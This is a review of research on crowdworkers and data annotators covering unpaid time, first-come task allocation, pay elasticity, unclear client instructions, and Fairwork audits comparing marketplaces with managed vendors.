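The logs in Hara and colleagues separate several sources of unpaid time, including returned tasks, which workers accept and then give up without submitting. Workers spent 45,778 of 143,981 recorded hours, almost a third, on these tasks. That is probably an overestimate. The total fell to 98,427 hours when the researchers counted overlapping time only once, so some of the returned hours must be time when a task sat in a worker's queue while she did another one or nothing at all.

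Workers spent about 4,600 hours between tasks, but this figure is probably too low because it includes only gaps of up to a minute. It leaves out a ten-minute wait for a new batch, for example.

Rejected work took up less than 1 per cent of the logged hours with a known payment outcome. Workers worry a lot about rejection, and they may keep it rare by returning doubtful tasks to protect their approval rating. If so, they lose time to unclear rules even when no client rejects their work.

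Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, measured more kinds of unpaid activity in a smaller group. For a week, 100 workers used an extension that recorded which Mechanical Turk page they had open and whether they were moving the mouse or typing. The workers, 45 of whom lived in India and 41 in the United States, completed 40,903 tasks.

The median worker spent 67 minutes a day on paid tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid activities. Median pay was $3.76 an hour for paid time alone and $2.83 when unpaid time was counted too. The unpaid activities included searching for tasks, watching particular clients' pages, messaging clients, checking earnings, and working on tasks that workers returned or that expired before they finished.

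Toxtli and colleagues deliberately undercounted unpaid work. They classed time spent reading instructions and taking breaks as neither paid nor unpaid, although clients don't pay for it. They also tracked only pages on Mechanical Turk, so time spent reading a workers' forum for tips did not count.

They also note that their $3.76 is close to Hara and colleagues' $3.18, and take this as a sign that the two tools agree. But the $3.18 is the median across separate stretches of work, not across workers, and it still includes tasks that workers returned without pay, so the agreement may be a coincidence. For the same reason, the difference between the $3.18 and Hara and colleagues' $1.77 for the median worker does not measure how much unpaid time lowers pay.

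Diaries can record waiting that a browser extension would miss. In *Sometimes It's Like Putting the Track in Front of the Rushing Train*, Lascău, Brumby and colleagues (2024) asked American workers who earned most of their income from marketplaces to record every ten minutes, for a day, what they were doing, and analysed the diaries of 18 of them. Workers who watched television while keeping an eye on the task list could count that time as waiting for work. In a second study, 12 workers recorded their screens for 90 minutes.

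The studies give very different shares of unpaid time, partly because they count different things:

| Evidence | Unpaid time counted | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues, logs | Gaps of up to a minute between tasks | 4% |
| Toxtli and colleagues, logs | Searching, checking pay, messages, returned and expired tasks | 33% |
| Lascău and colleagues, diaries | Waiting and searching | 22% |
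| Lascău and colleagues, screen recordings | Waiting and searching | 17% |

The logs also suggest that surveys such as the ILO's may exaggerate unpaid time. Before the week began, Toxtli and colleagues asked workers how long they spent on unpaid activities, and most overestimated. The size of the error is unclear. The study reports that the median worker overestimated by 14 per cent, but the median estimate was two hours a day and the median logged time was 33 minutes. These figures cannot both be right if they cover the same workers and measure time the same way.

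The breakdown of unpaid time also has problems. For tasks that expired, the study gives a mean of 32.3 minutes a day, a median of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. These figures cannot all be right, because a mean and a median can never differ by more than one standard deviation. The finding that unpaid time was a large part of the working day is more reliable than the ranking of its causes.

### Why marketplace work is hard to predict

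On Mechanical Turk and at least six other platforms, including Clickworker, Microworkers and Microsoft's UHRS, tasks go to whoever accepts them first rather than being assigned, according to Lascău and colleagues. This simple rule gets clients' batches finished quickly, but it makes workers compete for the last tasks in every good batch.

A large batch can disappear in minutes. If a client posts 10,000 images that take 30 seconds each, the batch contains about 83 hours of work, or more than two full-time weeks for one person. If 500 people start at once, they finish in ten minutes after doing 20 images each, and a worker who was away gets nothing. Batches run out even faster when workers reserve tasks. About 61 per cent of the workers in Hara and colleagues' logs had worked on tasks that overlapped.

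Many workers use software that alerts them to new tasks. Lehdonvirta, in *Flexibility in the Gig Economy*, interviewed ten Mechanical Turk workers in 2012 and 2013, and 20 workers on two other platforms. One woman got out of the shower halfway through to work on a batch. Most tasks paid perhaps $1 to $2 an hour, but occasional ones paid $10 to $20, so workers could reasonably give up low but certain pay for a chance of something better. One worker said people kept quiet about their tools because tasks would be taken even faster if everybody used them.

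Clients can use qualifications to limit a task to workers from certain countries or with a certain approval rating or number of approved tasks. About half of the tasks in the logs had at least one such requirement. The median hourly pay was nearly the same with requirements ($2.63) as without them ($2.45), but tasks that required a record of approved work paid $4.14. A new worker therefore had to build up a record on generally lower-paid tasks first. The logs contain only tasks that workers accepted, so they can't be used to count the tasks closed to a given worker.

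Among the 100 workers in the later study, the 21 who had done tasks reserved for workers with the "masters" qualification spent a median of 24 minutes a day on unpaid activities, compared with 43 for the others. Toxtli and colleagues suggest that masters may know the marketplace better or use better tools. The qualification may also give them access to a shorter and better list of tasks, so they have less to search through.

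Time limits make reserving tasks risky. If a client allows 300 seconds per task and a worker accepts 15 tasks that take 30 seconds each, she can finish only ten before the rest expire, and she loses any work she has done on the eleventh. Toxtli and colleagues found that the workers who lost the most time this way tended to have accepted many tasks at once. Some clients also exclude workers who let too many tasks expire, so an expired task can reduce a worker's later work as well as her current pay.

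When clients delay approval, workers do not know how much they will receive for finished work, or when. Hara and colleagues could find the client's decision for only 30 per cent of the tasks in their logs, because clients approved work whenever it suited them. In the later study, 97 per cent of workers looked at their dashboard, where they could see whether clients had paid, and they spent a median of about three minutes a day on it.

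These rules leave workers with some control over when they start and stop but little over how much they can earn in between. Participants in the diary study first marked the hours when they planned to work, and then recorded what they did:

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the working day | 8:06 a.m. | 8:21 a.m. |
| End of the working day | 6:23 p.m. | 7:00 p.m. |
| Hours worked | 8 h 17 min | 6 h 13 min |
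| Separate periods of work | 3 | 6 |
| Average length of a period | 3 h 22 min | 1 h 24 min |

The hours worked include an average of 1 hour 23 minutes of waiting and searching, which left about 4 hours 50 minutes of other work on a day when these workers had planned to work more than eight hours. Lascău and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a lack of suitable tasks. That is plausible, but people fall short of their plans for many other reasons, and the study had no comparison group of employees who also worked from home. It covers only one day per person, so it can't show whether workers made up the hours on other days.

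*Crowdworkers’ temporal flexibility is being traded for the convenience of requesters* (Lascău, Gould and colleagues, 2022) identified 19 platform features that move control over time from workers to clients, and checked which of them nine platforms available to Americans used. The platforms strongly favoured features that made working hours less predictable or restricted paid time. Some used more of the 19 features than others, so a marketplace doesn't have to use all of them. The number of features doesn't measure their effects, though. A platform with few of them could still be a worse place to work than one with many, if it offered far fewer tasks.

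### How workers respond to pay

Logs record what clients paid, but comparing higher- and lower-paying tasks does not isolate the effect of pay, because the higher-paying ones may also be harder or longer. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri, 2020) addressed this by reanalysing five experiments on Mechanical Turk that had offered workers randomly chosen payments. It also applied machine learning to a large set of tasks collected from the site, to remove the differences in pay that the tasks' other characteristics could explain.

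Both methods measure the elasticity of labour supply to a client, which is the percentage change in the work people will do for that client divided by the percentage change in pay. If workers easily move to better-paying clients, the elasticity is high, and a client who cuts pay loses nearly all its workers. The estimates were around 0.1, so a client who cuts pay by 10 per cent loses only about 1 per cent of the work, and one who doubles pay gets about 7 per cent more.

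Economists call an employer's power to hold down wages in this way monopsony power. A short calculation shows how large it could be. Suppose a finished item is worth *v* to the client, who pays *w* for it and gets *N*(*w*) items at that price. The client's gain is (*v* − *w*) × *N*(*w*). Raising *w* brings in more items but costs more for every item, including those that workers would have done anyway. With elasticity *ε*, the gain is greatest at:

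***w* = *v* × *ε* ÷ (1 + *ε*)**

With an elasticity of 10, a client could get away with paying about 91 per cent of the item's value, and with an elasticity of 0.1, about 9 per cent. Many clients paid more. Some wanted batches finished quickly, some may have felt obliged to pay a decent rate, and few are likely to have known the elasticity.

The result is surprising because workers can change clients on a marketplace in a few clicks. One possible explanation is the unpaid time in the logs. A worker who has found a usable batch may keep going after a pay cut because she would lose more by searching for another batch. If so, first-come allocation holds down wages as well as making the work irregular. The pay experiments do not test this explanation, since they varied the payment but not the allocation rule.

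Low elasticity weakens the idea that competition between clients protects workers' pay, but it is not evidence that vendors pay better. The experiments included no vendors, and a vendor in a town with few other office jobs may have similar power over its employees.

### What control over time is worth

Yin, Suri and Gray, in *Running Out of Time*, tested the effect of tight deadlines by giving some workers on an online labour marketplace more control over their time within a task. Workers with more control spread their work out differently and did more work of similar quality. Because workers were assigned at random, these differences must come from the time limit and not from the kind of person who chooses relaxed tasks. In a second experiment, workers were willing to give up a significant amount of pay for this control.

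This suggests that some of the unpredictability is unnecessary. If a client can allow more time and get at least as much work done, a short deadline is bad for both sides. A short deadline may still make sense for a client who needs answers within minutes, for example to run a service that secretly relies on human workers.

In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, Mas and Pallais (2017) measured how much applicants for jobs at a national call centre in the United States valued different schedules. Applicants chose between a regular office job, from nine to five on weekdays, and the same job with a different schedule or location. The researchers randomly varied the difference in pay between the two. An applicant who chooses the regular job when it pays $3 an hour less must value its schedule at $3 an hour or more.

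The average applicant would give up 20 per cent of their pay to avoid a job in which the employer set the schedule a week in advance. This was mostly because applicants disliked working evenings and weekends, not because the schedule was unpredictable. Most applicants would not give up any pay to choose their own hours.

These results don't fit the usual arguments for marketplaces or vendors very well. Most of these applicants would not pay for flexible hours, which defenders of marketplaces often stress. Defenders of vendors stress regular employment, but many vendor employees in India and Kenya work rotating shifts that include nights, which is close to what the applicants most wanted to avoid.

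A week's notice is also far more than marketplace workers get, and an applicant who doesn't mind learning her shifts a week ahead might object strongly to learning them only seconds ahead. Marketplace workers may value flexible hours more than call-centre applicants do, since some chose a marketplace because they could not work fixed shifts. The 20 per cent figure is therefore good evidence about one kind of job in one country, but a poor guide to how much a Venezuelan annotator would give up for a fixed schedule.

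### Unclear tasks

In the week studied by Toxtli and colleagues, 92 per cent of workers returned at least one task after starting it, and 51 per cent wrote to a client. These figures suggest that workers often don't know what a task involves until they start it, but logs can't show why a worker returned a task. The instructions may be confusing, the page may be broken, or the pay may be too low for the effort.

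Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017) studied task clarity more directly in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*. They surveyed 100 workers on the platform CrowdFlower about unclear tasks, then had workers rate the clarity of about 7,100 tasks from Mechanical Turk. The raters largely agreed with each other. Some types of task were clearer than others, and clarity showed no steady trend over time.

The agreement suggests that confusion depends on how a client writes a task, not just on who reads it. However, the ratings measure only whether a task seems clear. A worker can find an instruction clear and still interpret it differently from the client, and she may discover this only when the client rejects her work.

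In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) systematically altered the design of a model task to see how following or breaking common advice on writing tasks affected accuracy, speed, trust and workers' satisfaction. Changing one feature while keeping the task the same separates the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the work. Comparing real tasks can't separate them, because clients who write careful instructions may also pay more or post easier work.

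Neither study measured how unclear tasks affected workers' income, and neither included a supervisor who could answer questions. The studies can show that better-written tasks would help on a marketplace, but not whether vendors' employees understand the rules better than marketplace workers do.

### Marketplaces and managed platforms compared

Each of these experiments changed one feature, such as the price or the deadline. None gave the same tasks to a marketplace and a managed team and then recorded the workers' pay, hours and understanding of the rules. The closest comparison is Lehdonvirta's, which is based on interviews and includes two companies that managed their workers more than Mechanical Turk did.

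CloudFactory, which now appears in lists of data-work employers, once paid students in Kathmandu by the piece to work from home. It set each worker a weekly minimum earnings target, typically 600 rupees, and a weekly maximum, typically 1,500 rupees, which rose to 3,500 when clients sent more work. The maximum kept any one worker from taking all the work. Workers also belonged to teams of five that met weekly and discussed difficult tasks.

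In interviews, CloudFactory workers reported no serious problems managing their time. But a cap that guarantees everyone some work also stops anyone from earning much. Workers typically earned 1,000 to 2,000 rupees a week (about $10 to $20), less than the 2,500 that a new civil servant earned full-time.

The founders of the other company, MobileWorks, set out to improve on Mechanical Turk. The company assigned tasks to workers according to their skills and promoted some workers to train and supervise the rest. The interviewed workers, all in the Philippines, typically earned $60 to $100 a week, about what a local outsourcing office paid for similar work, but their earnings varied greatly with the amount of work available. During some of the interviews, no work was available. One man, who had left an outsourcing job to rely on MobileWorks, had gone three days without a task. He slept in front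 of his computer and stayed online for almost 20 hours a day.

His case separates two causes of unpredictable work that occur together on a marketplace, competition between workers for tasks and a shortage of orders. Assigning tasks removes the competition, but workers may still have to wait when the platform has too few orders. CloudFactory avoided this by adjusting its caps to the amount of work it had, which spread the shortage but did not end it.

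Lehdonvirta concludes that workers' control over their time depended on how much work was available and how badly they needed it. Differences in need make the three platforms hard to compare, because the CloudFactory workers were mostly students supported by their parents, while the MobileWorks interviewees were all serious about earning an income online. Three days without tasks might have troubled a student in Kathmandu less than the man in the Philippines. Lehdonvirta contacted the CloudFactory and MobileWorks workers with the companies' permission but found the Mechanical Turk workers through an online forum, so the groups may differ in how freely they complained.

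## What task instructions show about rules

Experiments on task wording can isolate the effect of clearer instructions, but the workers in them had no supervisor to ask. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied real instructions given to workers with and without supervisors. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of texts, habits and objects that makes an arrangement seem natural.

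### Where the documents came from

Between 2019 and 2021, Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 workers, six managers of vendors in four countries, and eight people at companies that order data work. Ten of the workers were employees of a vendor in Buenos Aires that the researchers call Alamo. The other 31 worked from Venezuela on the platforms Tasksource, Workerhub and Clickrating. The researchers also did tasks on the platforms, and at Alamo they sat in on briefings and client meetings.

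The paper can't show whether, for example, threats are more common on platforms, because its sample of documents is not random and it gives no count for each source. Workers supplied many of the documents, and the researchers found others online.

### How instructions reach workers

The client nearly always decides what the labels are, both on platforms and at vendors. The two differ in how the client's instructions reach the worker.

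On the platforms, the instruction document is usually all the training a worker gets, except at Tasksource, where coaches run week-long courses called "boot camps". One worker, Cecilia, said the company told trainees to think like a machine, not a human.

At Alamo, the client sometimes emails the instructions as a PDF to an area manager, who passes them to a project manager. The project manager puts together a team, and its leaders hold one or more meetings to explain the project, answer questions and watch the first attempts. For Alamo's largest client, an e-commerce company, managers and team leaders wrote the instructions together with the client, as the theory of embedded ties predicts for two companies that had worked together for four years. The annotators did not share this influence and received the finished instructions.

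Tasks and instructions also change while the work is under way. On Workerhub, a client wrote a guide to labelling adult content in images, then added videos without updating it, and workers could not apply the old rules to them. In a guide to street scenes, a client told workers to use the label "pedestrian" for anyone sitting on the ground or a bench. In an update underneath, the client told them to use "pedestrian lying down" for anyone lying on a bench, or lying or sitting on the ground. A worker who stopped reading before the update would mislabel people sitting on the ground.

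Alamo records the changes that clients request. If a client is dissatisfied, managers can use this record to prove that the team followed the instructions it had. The record could also protect an annotator whose work a reviewer marks as wrong, but Miceli and Posada do not describe such a case.

Several clients on the platforms threatened in their instructions to cut off access and pay for workers who gave low-quality answers. One client told workers to cancel any laser scan in which stationary objects seemed to have shifted enough to look 0.3 metres larger than normal. Anyone who worked on such a scan would not be paid. Workers therefore had to inspect the whole scene before they started, and they earned nothing for the inspection if they found a fault.

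A worker who loses an account also loses any unpaid earnings, and the platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12. Workers averaged about $20 a week, so a worker could lose more than half a week's income.

Alamo's written instructions contained no such threats, because managers dealt with poor work in reviews and evaluations. The researchers' own summary of their findings, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, instead gives the impression that vendors' documents constantly remind workers they can be fired. The full paper is more reliable on this point because it quotes the platforms' warnings and explains why Alamo had none.

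### What "clear rules" can mean

Rules can be clear because the task description is precise, because workers know how their work will be judged and the criteria stay the same, or because workers can ask questions and contest decisions. A work arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another.

| | Platforms in Venezuela | Alamo in Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | Written guide, mostly in English, with fixed labels | Written guide, plus briefings from local staff |
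| Criteria of judgement | Automatic scoring that workers cannot inspect | Reviewers and quality analysts, who try to match the client's view |
| Questions and appeals | Hardly any | Through supervisors, and sometimes up to the client |

Platforms can have more precise task descriptions than managed vendors. The 0.3-metre rule is exact, whereas Alamo's staff once had to invent a project's categories themselves. Coase's reasoning suggests this is because a client who won't be there to answer questions has to write more down in advance.

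Precise instructions help less when workers don't share the client's language or assumptions. Yolima, who worked on Tasksource, made most of her mistakes on bathroom fittings, because things she would call a shower had another name in the American categories. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech on Workerhub, said the real posts were harder to label than the easy examples in the guide. As a Latino, he would consider a demand to kick Latinos out hateful, but he expected the client to reject that label.

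Platform workers have more trouble learning how the platform judges them. Tasksource and Workerhub show workers their accuracy score but not how it is calculated. According to Miceli and Posada, the software checks answers against the client's and repeats items workers have already labelled to see whether their answers change. It also seems to compare workers' answers with one another, an inference that rests partly on earlier research on Mechanical Turk.

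Comparing workers with each other can penalise someone for understanding the client correctly. If 60 per cent of workers misread an unclear instruction, and the software treats the majority answer of five workers as the right one, it will accept the misreading about 68 per cent of the time. A worker who reads the instruction as the client meant it will then lose points, so predicting what other workers will say is safer for her. The guides that Venezuelan workers write for each other help them do this, because people who follow the same guide tend to give the same answers.

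Platform workers also had little chance to question a judgement. Juan lost his Workerhub account although his accuracy was high. He didn't ask why, because he believed asking in the company's chat channel would lead to a ban. He opened another account with the same email address, worked for a week, and lost that account and its earnings too. On Clickrating, clients at least let workers comment on the search results and other output they rated.

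### How vendors settle doubtful labels

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork and 24 interviews to describe how two vendors, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, handled labels that workers were unsure about. The Buenos Aires vendor is almost certainly Alamo, because the dates, the pay and even the staff's code names match those in the other paper about Alamo. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence about it.

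In Buenos Aires, annotators took their doubts to a reviewer. If the reviewer didn't know the answer, the question went to the team leader, then to a quality analyst, and if necessary to the contact person at the client, who had the final say. At both vendors, workers asked a superior more often than they settled doubts among themselves, so the theory that embedded workers learn the rules from colleagues needs some correction. Miceli and Posada did see colleagues at Alamo advising each other, but mainly on how to get through projects faster and more easily.

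Colleagues, including team leaders and quality analysts, cannot explain a rule that the client has not made. A possible client once asked Alamo and several competitors to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station on video, and let them choose the categories. The team started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether an ambulance needed its own category. Elisabeth, a reviewer, said they were not used to such ambiguity. The team did not know how the client would judge the work, and Nati, the quality analyst, said they tried to guess what it would value most.

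Written rules and a helpful supervisor did not guarantee correct answers either. On an earlier project with clear instructions, Elisabeth was sure she understood them until the client told the team that everything was wrong. A salaried employee can cope with such a correction more easily than someone paid by the piece, but she still learns of the error only after doing the work.

The Sofia vendor shows that workers can have someone to ask about their tasks without being employees. It had three salaried staff and about 60 freelancers, who mostly worked from home and earned a fixed sum per picture. Ali, an annotator who also coordinated projects, answered their questions in a chat channel, translated the briefings into Arabic, and called people into the office when their labels disagreed. The freelancers could get an explanation much as Alamo's employees could, but many wanted steadier work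 and income.

Rules can also seem clearer than they are. One client emailed the Sofia team short instructions to mark every face in a set of photographs and label its sex, age group and ethnicity. Ali said that everything was clear and that nobody had asked him a question, but he recalled that the category "woman" began at 15, while the email gave 16. The client's seven ethnic labels, which included Caucasian, Chinese and Latino, did not cover people from the Middle East, although about 98 per cent of the vendor's workers were refugees from there. These workers would probably have rated the task as very clear if a researcher had asked them.

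### Clear instructions without a say in them

Supervisors at the vendors made instructions easier to follow. An Alamo annotator could ask which label to use and get an answer, sometimes from the client itself. Challenging an instruction was no easier, because managers filtered out concerns about whether it was right, and these concerns hardly ever reached the client.

Alamo's e-commerce client wanted to train software to recognise forged identity documents. Alamo asked its staff to photograph their own documents and those of relatives, then make altered copies with a different name, address or portrait. Some of them were uneasy and had questions. A manager said they had to convince the workers that nobody would misuse their documents, without revealing too much of the client's plan, because Alamo had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The workers signed consent forms, and the client set up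 a secure system to store the images. Every worker had precise instructions and a manager to talk to, but the manager could not tell them everything they might have wanted to know.

Miceli and Posada attribute the silence largely to dependence. Workers with few other job options have good reason not to annoy a client. Alamo deliberately recruits people from poor neighbourhoods whom other employers would not hire, and one project manager said the company prefers not to take applicants who could find a job elsewhere. Many of its workers said it was the best job they had had, although it paid the legal minimum, $1.70 an hour in 2019.

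But some workers may keep quiet because they think the client is right. Miceli and colleagues found that annotators generally assumed clients knew best, since clients knew what the product was for. After the client's correction, Elisabeth concluded that she had been wrong. Workers who are afraid need protection from dismissal, but those who defer to the client may need to know more about the product. Alamo's workers said they wanted to know more about clients and their products. The interviews cannot show how much of the silence comes from fear and how much from deference.

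How much say workers need is also debatable. The client pays for labels that fit its product, and someone has to settle questions such as whether an SUV counts as a car. Workers at both vendors said clear instructions, simple tools and fewer categories made their jobs easier, and the freedom of the petrol-station project made them anxious. For ordinary labels, they may value a quick answer more than a say in the decision. A say matters more when a mistaken instruction costs workers money or when the client asks for something from their private lives.

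Alamo's workers changed some rules by organising, rather than by asking questions about labels. They demanded and got a fixed salary and benefits instead of contractor status. In 2019 they were negotiating for a better health plan and permission to work from home, which other departments already had. They got remote work in 2020, probably in part because of the pandemic.

### Why clients write unclear instructions

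Clients often know little about how workers do the tasks. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 clients in the United States, 46 of whom had used Mechanical Turk. Most wanted data for research, and 14 wanted it for commercial products. Graduate students recruited the clients, partly through their professional networks, so academics are probably overrepresented.

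Few of these clients had formal preparation. Seventeen learned to post tasks from colleagues, 15 from web searches, 15 from the platform's documentation and nine from YouTube, and some used several of these sources. Seven used no instructions, and only three got direct help from the platform company. Of those who explained how they estimated how long a task would take, 12 guessed, nine asked members of their own laboratory to try it, and three ran a pilot with workers.

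A bad estimate of how long a task takes affects workers' pay. A client who wants to pay $12 an hour and guesses that a task takes five minutes will offer $1 for it. If workers need eight minutes, perhaps because they have to read the instructions twice, they earn $7.50 an hour. A pilot would reveal the error and any confusing instructions that caused it.

Clients also judged the work by tests they had improvised. Some rejected answers that differed from the majority's, and others looked for suspicious patterns, such as always choosing option B. One rejected submissions completed much faster than the client's own team thought appropriate. Someone who draws boxes all day could fail this test because her skill makes her fast. Two clients described judging answers more or less by instinct. Workers who follow every written instruction may still not know about these criteria. Clients have a reason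 to keep some of them secret, since a published test for careless work is easier to cheat.

Some clients keep task descriptions vague on purpose. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people, nearly all in the United States, who design online tasks involving hate speech, violence and other disturbing material. Several feared that a detailed warning would bias workers' answers. One described using vague wording, such as asking for opinions about a computer system, when the real subject was sensitive. Others worried that warnings and screening would leave them with too few workers.

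That reasoning makes sense if a researcher wants spontaneous reactions, but it hardly applies to drawing boxes around pedestrians. Vague descriptions also caused problems for clients. One designer noticed that workers wrote shorter and vaguer answers when the warning was inadequate, perhaps because they were trying not to think about painful memories.

Designers had little reason to improve their instructions. One received a template from a supervisor and reused it unchanged. Another said that the company had guidelines but that nobody would face consequences for ignoring them. One stopped asking workers for feedback, believing that people complain simply because they can. On one platform, the feedback form appeared only at the end of a task, so workers who had given up, and might have had the most to say, never saw it. Qian and colleagues asked about warnings, not labelling rules, but the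 same habits could easily keep other instructions unclear.

Clients can make rules unclear by writing too much or by leaving terms undefined. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a study of data for systems such as driver assistance, one expert objected to 140-page guidelines. Another said one project's guidelines never defined which pedestrians counted as "relevant", so annotators disagreed. Intermediaries such as vendors can simplify rules or distort them. The first expert's company frequently revised clients' guidelines to make them more efficient, but the second expert said instructions were incomplete or altered by the time they reached annotators.

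Clients do not need to talk to every worker to find such problems. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), researchers collected conversations for AI systems that look up documents before they answer. They could talk directly to internal annotators but not to external ones. The internal annotators reported many of the problems that later appeared in the external annotators' work, and the researchers used this feedback to improve the external annotators' written guidelines and video tutorials. A marketplace client could use a small paid group of workers in a similar way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies apply ethical principles, reports that some companies have also tried to improve communication between engineers and annotation teams.

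### Rules that workers learn from each other

Platform workers also have to learn rules that clients leave out of the instructions, such as how quickly to reply and which ratings hurt them. *Ghostcrafting AI* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025) examines how people in Bangladesh learn these rules, using eight months of fieldwork and interviews with 34 workers and trainers. Fifteen of the 34 did data annotation. Most of them used freelancing platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, where workers deal with clients directly, so the findings apply less to platforms that hand out anonymous tasks.

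Trainers and peers taught newcomers to reply to clients within an hour and always send the final message in a conversation, which workers called the "Last-Message-Rule". It isn't clear whether the platforms enforce this rule or workers have inferred it from experience. Workers felt obliged to obey it, which made it hard to rest. One worker received a warning after a short break that he had announced in advance.

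Clients may not know the unwritten rules either. One worker said that clients think four stars out of five is a good rating, but that on Fiverr anything below five harms a worker's prospects. Some clients wrote warm reviews but gave two or three stars. A worker can therefore lose future work even when the client is satisfied.

Peers could not explain decisions that the platform did not explain. Twelve participants described penalties or bans without an adequate explanation or a human review. One had built a chatbot to detect offensive language, and the platform's software flagged his account because his test files contained offensive phrases. Another lost his account and $45 for completing a job that turned out to be a university assignment, although the platform had let the client advertise it.

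Other workers' advice could also be wrong. For example, experienced freelancers told newcomers to bid at rates too low to live on. Rahman and Sultana recruited partly through training centres, where people are more likely to have peers and mentors. People who start alone at home may learn the rules only by breaking them.

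## Audits of vendors and platforms

Workers' job security and what they can do about an unfair score depend on contracts and company procedures that outsiders rarely see. Auditors have obtained some of these documents by asking the companies or by using the law.

### How Fairwork scores companies

Fairwork scores a company out of ten on five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only after it has earned the first. Researchers read public documents, ask managers for evidence, and survey or interview workers. They show the company a provisional score, and the company can change its policies and send new evidence before the researchers decide the final score. Researchers withhold a point when they find too little evidence, so a company that misses a point may still meet the standard.

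Online platforms and vendors have separate criteria. These bear most directly on steady pay, steady work and clear rules:

| | Vendors | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, first point | Minimum wage for all hours, on time and in full | Payment on time for all completed work |
| Pay, second point | Local living wage | Local minimum wage for most workers |
| Conditions, first point | Limits on hours and protection from the risks of the task | Measures against overwork and an oversupply of workers |
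| Contracts, first point | Clear written contract that can last as long as the project | Clear terms and notice of changes |
| Contracts, second point | Option of a permanent job after three years | Freedom to refuse tasks without a penalty |
| Management, first point | Right to appeal against dismissal and discipline | Right to appeal, with a human to contact |
| Management, second point | Explanations of decisions made by AI systems, and appeals against them | Information on how the platform allocates work |

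The same score therefore means different things for vendors and platforms. A vendor must pay everyone the minimum wage to earn its first pay point, whereas a platform can earn both pay points without paying more than the minimum wage.

The criteria for clear rules cover contracts, discipline and pay, but none of them tests whether workers understand their task instructions. A vendor could earn every point for contracts and management even if its annotators disagreed about whether to label an ambulance as a truck.

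Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026), an audit of the Estonian vendor Tinkogroup, uses revised criteria for vendors. To meet them, vendors must now tell workers how they calculate wages and let them comment on targets and performance measures. Vendors no longer have to pay severance when they decide not to renew a worker's contract, or let workers choose their shifts.

### Scores for online platforms

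Fairwork (2025) rated 16 platforms, partly on the basis of a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries.

| Score out of 10 | Platforms |
|---|---|
| 8 | ComeUp, Elharefa, Translated |
| 7 | Creative Words, Terawork |
| 5 | Prolific |
| 4 | SoyFreelancer |
| 3 | Appen |
| 2 | Fiverr, Remotasks |
| 1 | Clickworker, PeoplePerHour, Upwork |
| 0 | Amazon Mechanical Turk, Freelancer, Microworkers |

The data-work marketplaces that researchers have studied most score near the bottom. The five highest-scoring platforms mainly offer translation or freelance services, where a job is usually much larger than labeling a single image. Some low scores may also reflect missing evidence, because when managers don't cooperate, the researchers have only public documents and workers' answers.

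Nine platforms, including Remotasks and Appen, earned the point for managing competition and overwork. Remotasks had limited how many tasks one worker can claim, to leave some for others, and had begun to pay for time spent loading and reviewing tasks. These changes address the reserving of tasks and unpaid preparation, both of which appeared in the Mechanical Turk logs. But only 35 per cent of the workers surveyed across all platforms felt secure about their earnings all or most of the time.

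### Whether a marketplace can have clear rules

Prolific specialises in academic research and has also started selling data services to AI developers. It does not employ its workers, but it earned both of Fairwork's points for contracts. Fairwork was satisfied that Prolific's terms were clear, that workers could refuse tasks without harming their reputation, and that the platform encouraged clients to explain how they would use the work.

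Prolific also earned the point for paying workers for everything they complete. The seven platforms with this point require clients to deposit the money before a job begins and have rules against unfair rejections. On Mechanical Turk, workers had to appeal rejections to the client.

Prolific did not earn the points for a minimum wage or for appeals against disciplinary decisions. Its rules seem clearest about ordinary tasks and less adequate when the platform itself penalises a worker.

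Two freelancing platforms have gone further in their written policies. Elharefa, based in Egypt, now requires fees above the local minimum wage and makes clients estimate how long a job will take, so that workers can check the fee. If a client rejects the work, the worker may redo it, and Elharefa's staff mediate disputes. Terawork lets workers report clients who offer less than the minimum wage, and penalises those clients.

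Elharefa's score rose from 1 to 8 after it made 14 such changes to its terms. The higher score is good evidence that a platform can write clear rules but weak evidence that the rules work, because the changes were recent and Fairwork said they still had to be checked in practice. A pay floor that relies on the client's time estimate can fail if the estimate is too low, and few of the American clients that Rothschild and colleagues interviewed had tested their tasks on workers. Workers also have to know that a rule exists. Forty per cent of those surveyed did not know of any appeals process, though some of them used platforms that may not have one.

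None of these rules requires anyone to supply work. Elharefa can punish clients who pay too little, but it cannot make them post jobs. Prolific has added email alerts and a browser extension that help people find tasks, which may shorten the search without adding any tasks. On this evidence, a marketplace can provide much of the clarity about rules that people expect from an employer, but not a predictable flow of work.

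### One company in both forms

Appen appears in both sets of scores. It runs a platform for freelancers and also employs people at delivery centres. Fairwork audited its centre in Imus, near Manila, where about 1,400 people do data work, and gave it 4 out of 10.

Appen's employees in Imus can contest quality audits and other evaluations that affect their performance scores, and can appeal against dismissal within five working days. Appen earned both management points there but neither as a platform. Because the same company was assessed in both roles, this is some of the best available evidence that rules are easier to contest at a vendor than on a platform. It isn't conclusive, since the criteria for vendors and platforms differ and Appen improved its procedures in Imus during the audit.

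The audit's findings on job stability are much worse. Workers in Imus have project-based contracts with no end date. When a client sends less work, Appen puts some of them on unpaid "mandatory time off." Managers said this usually lasts no longer than a week and that they try to move people to other projects. One annotator said she had sometimes gone months without pay and had once received a week's notice that a project was ending.

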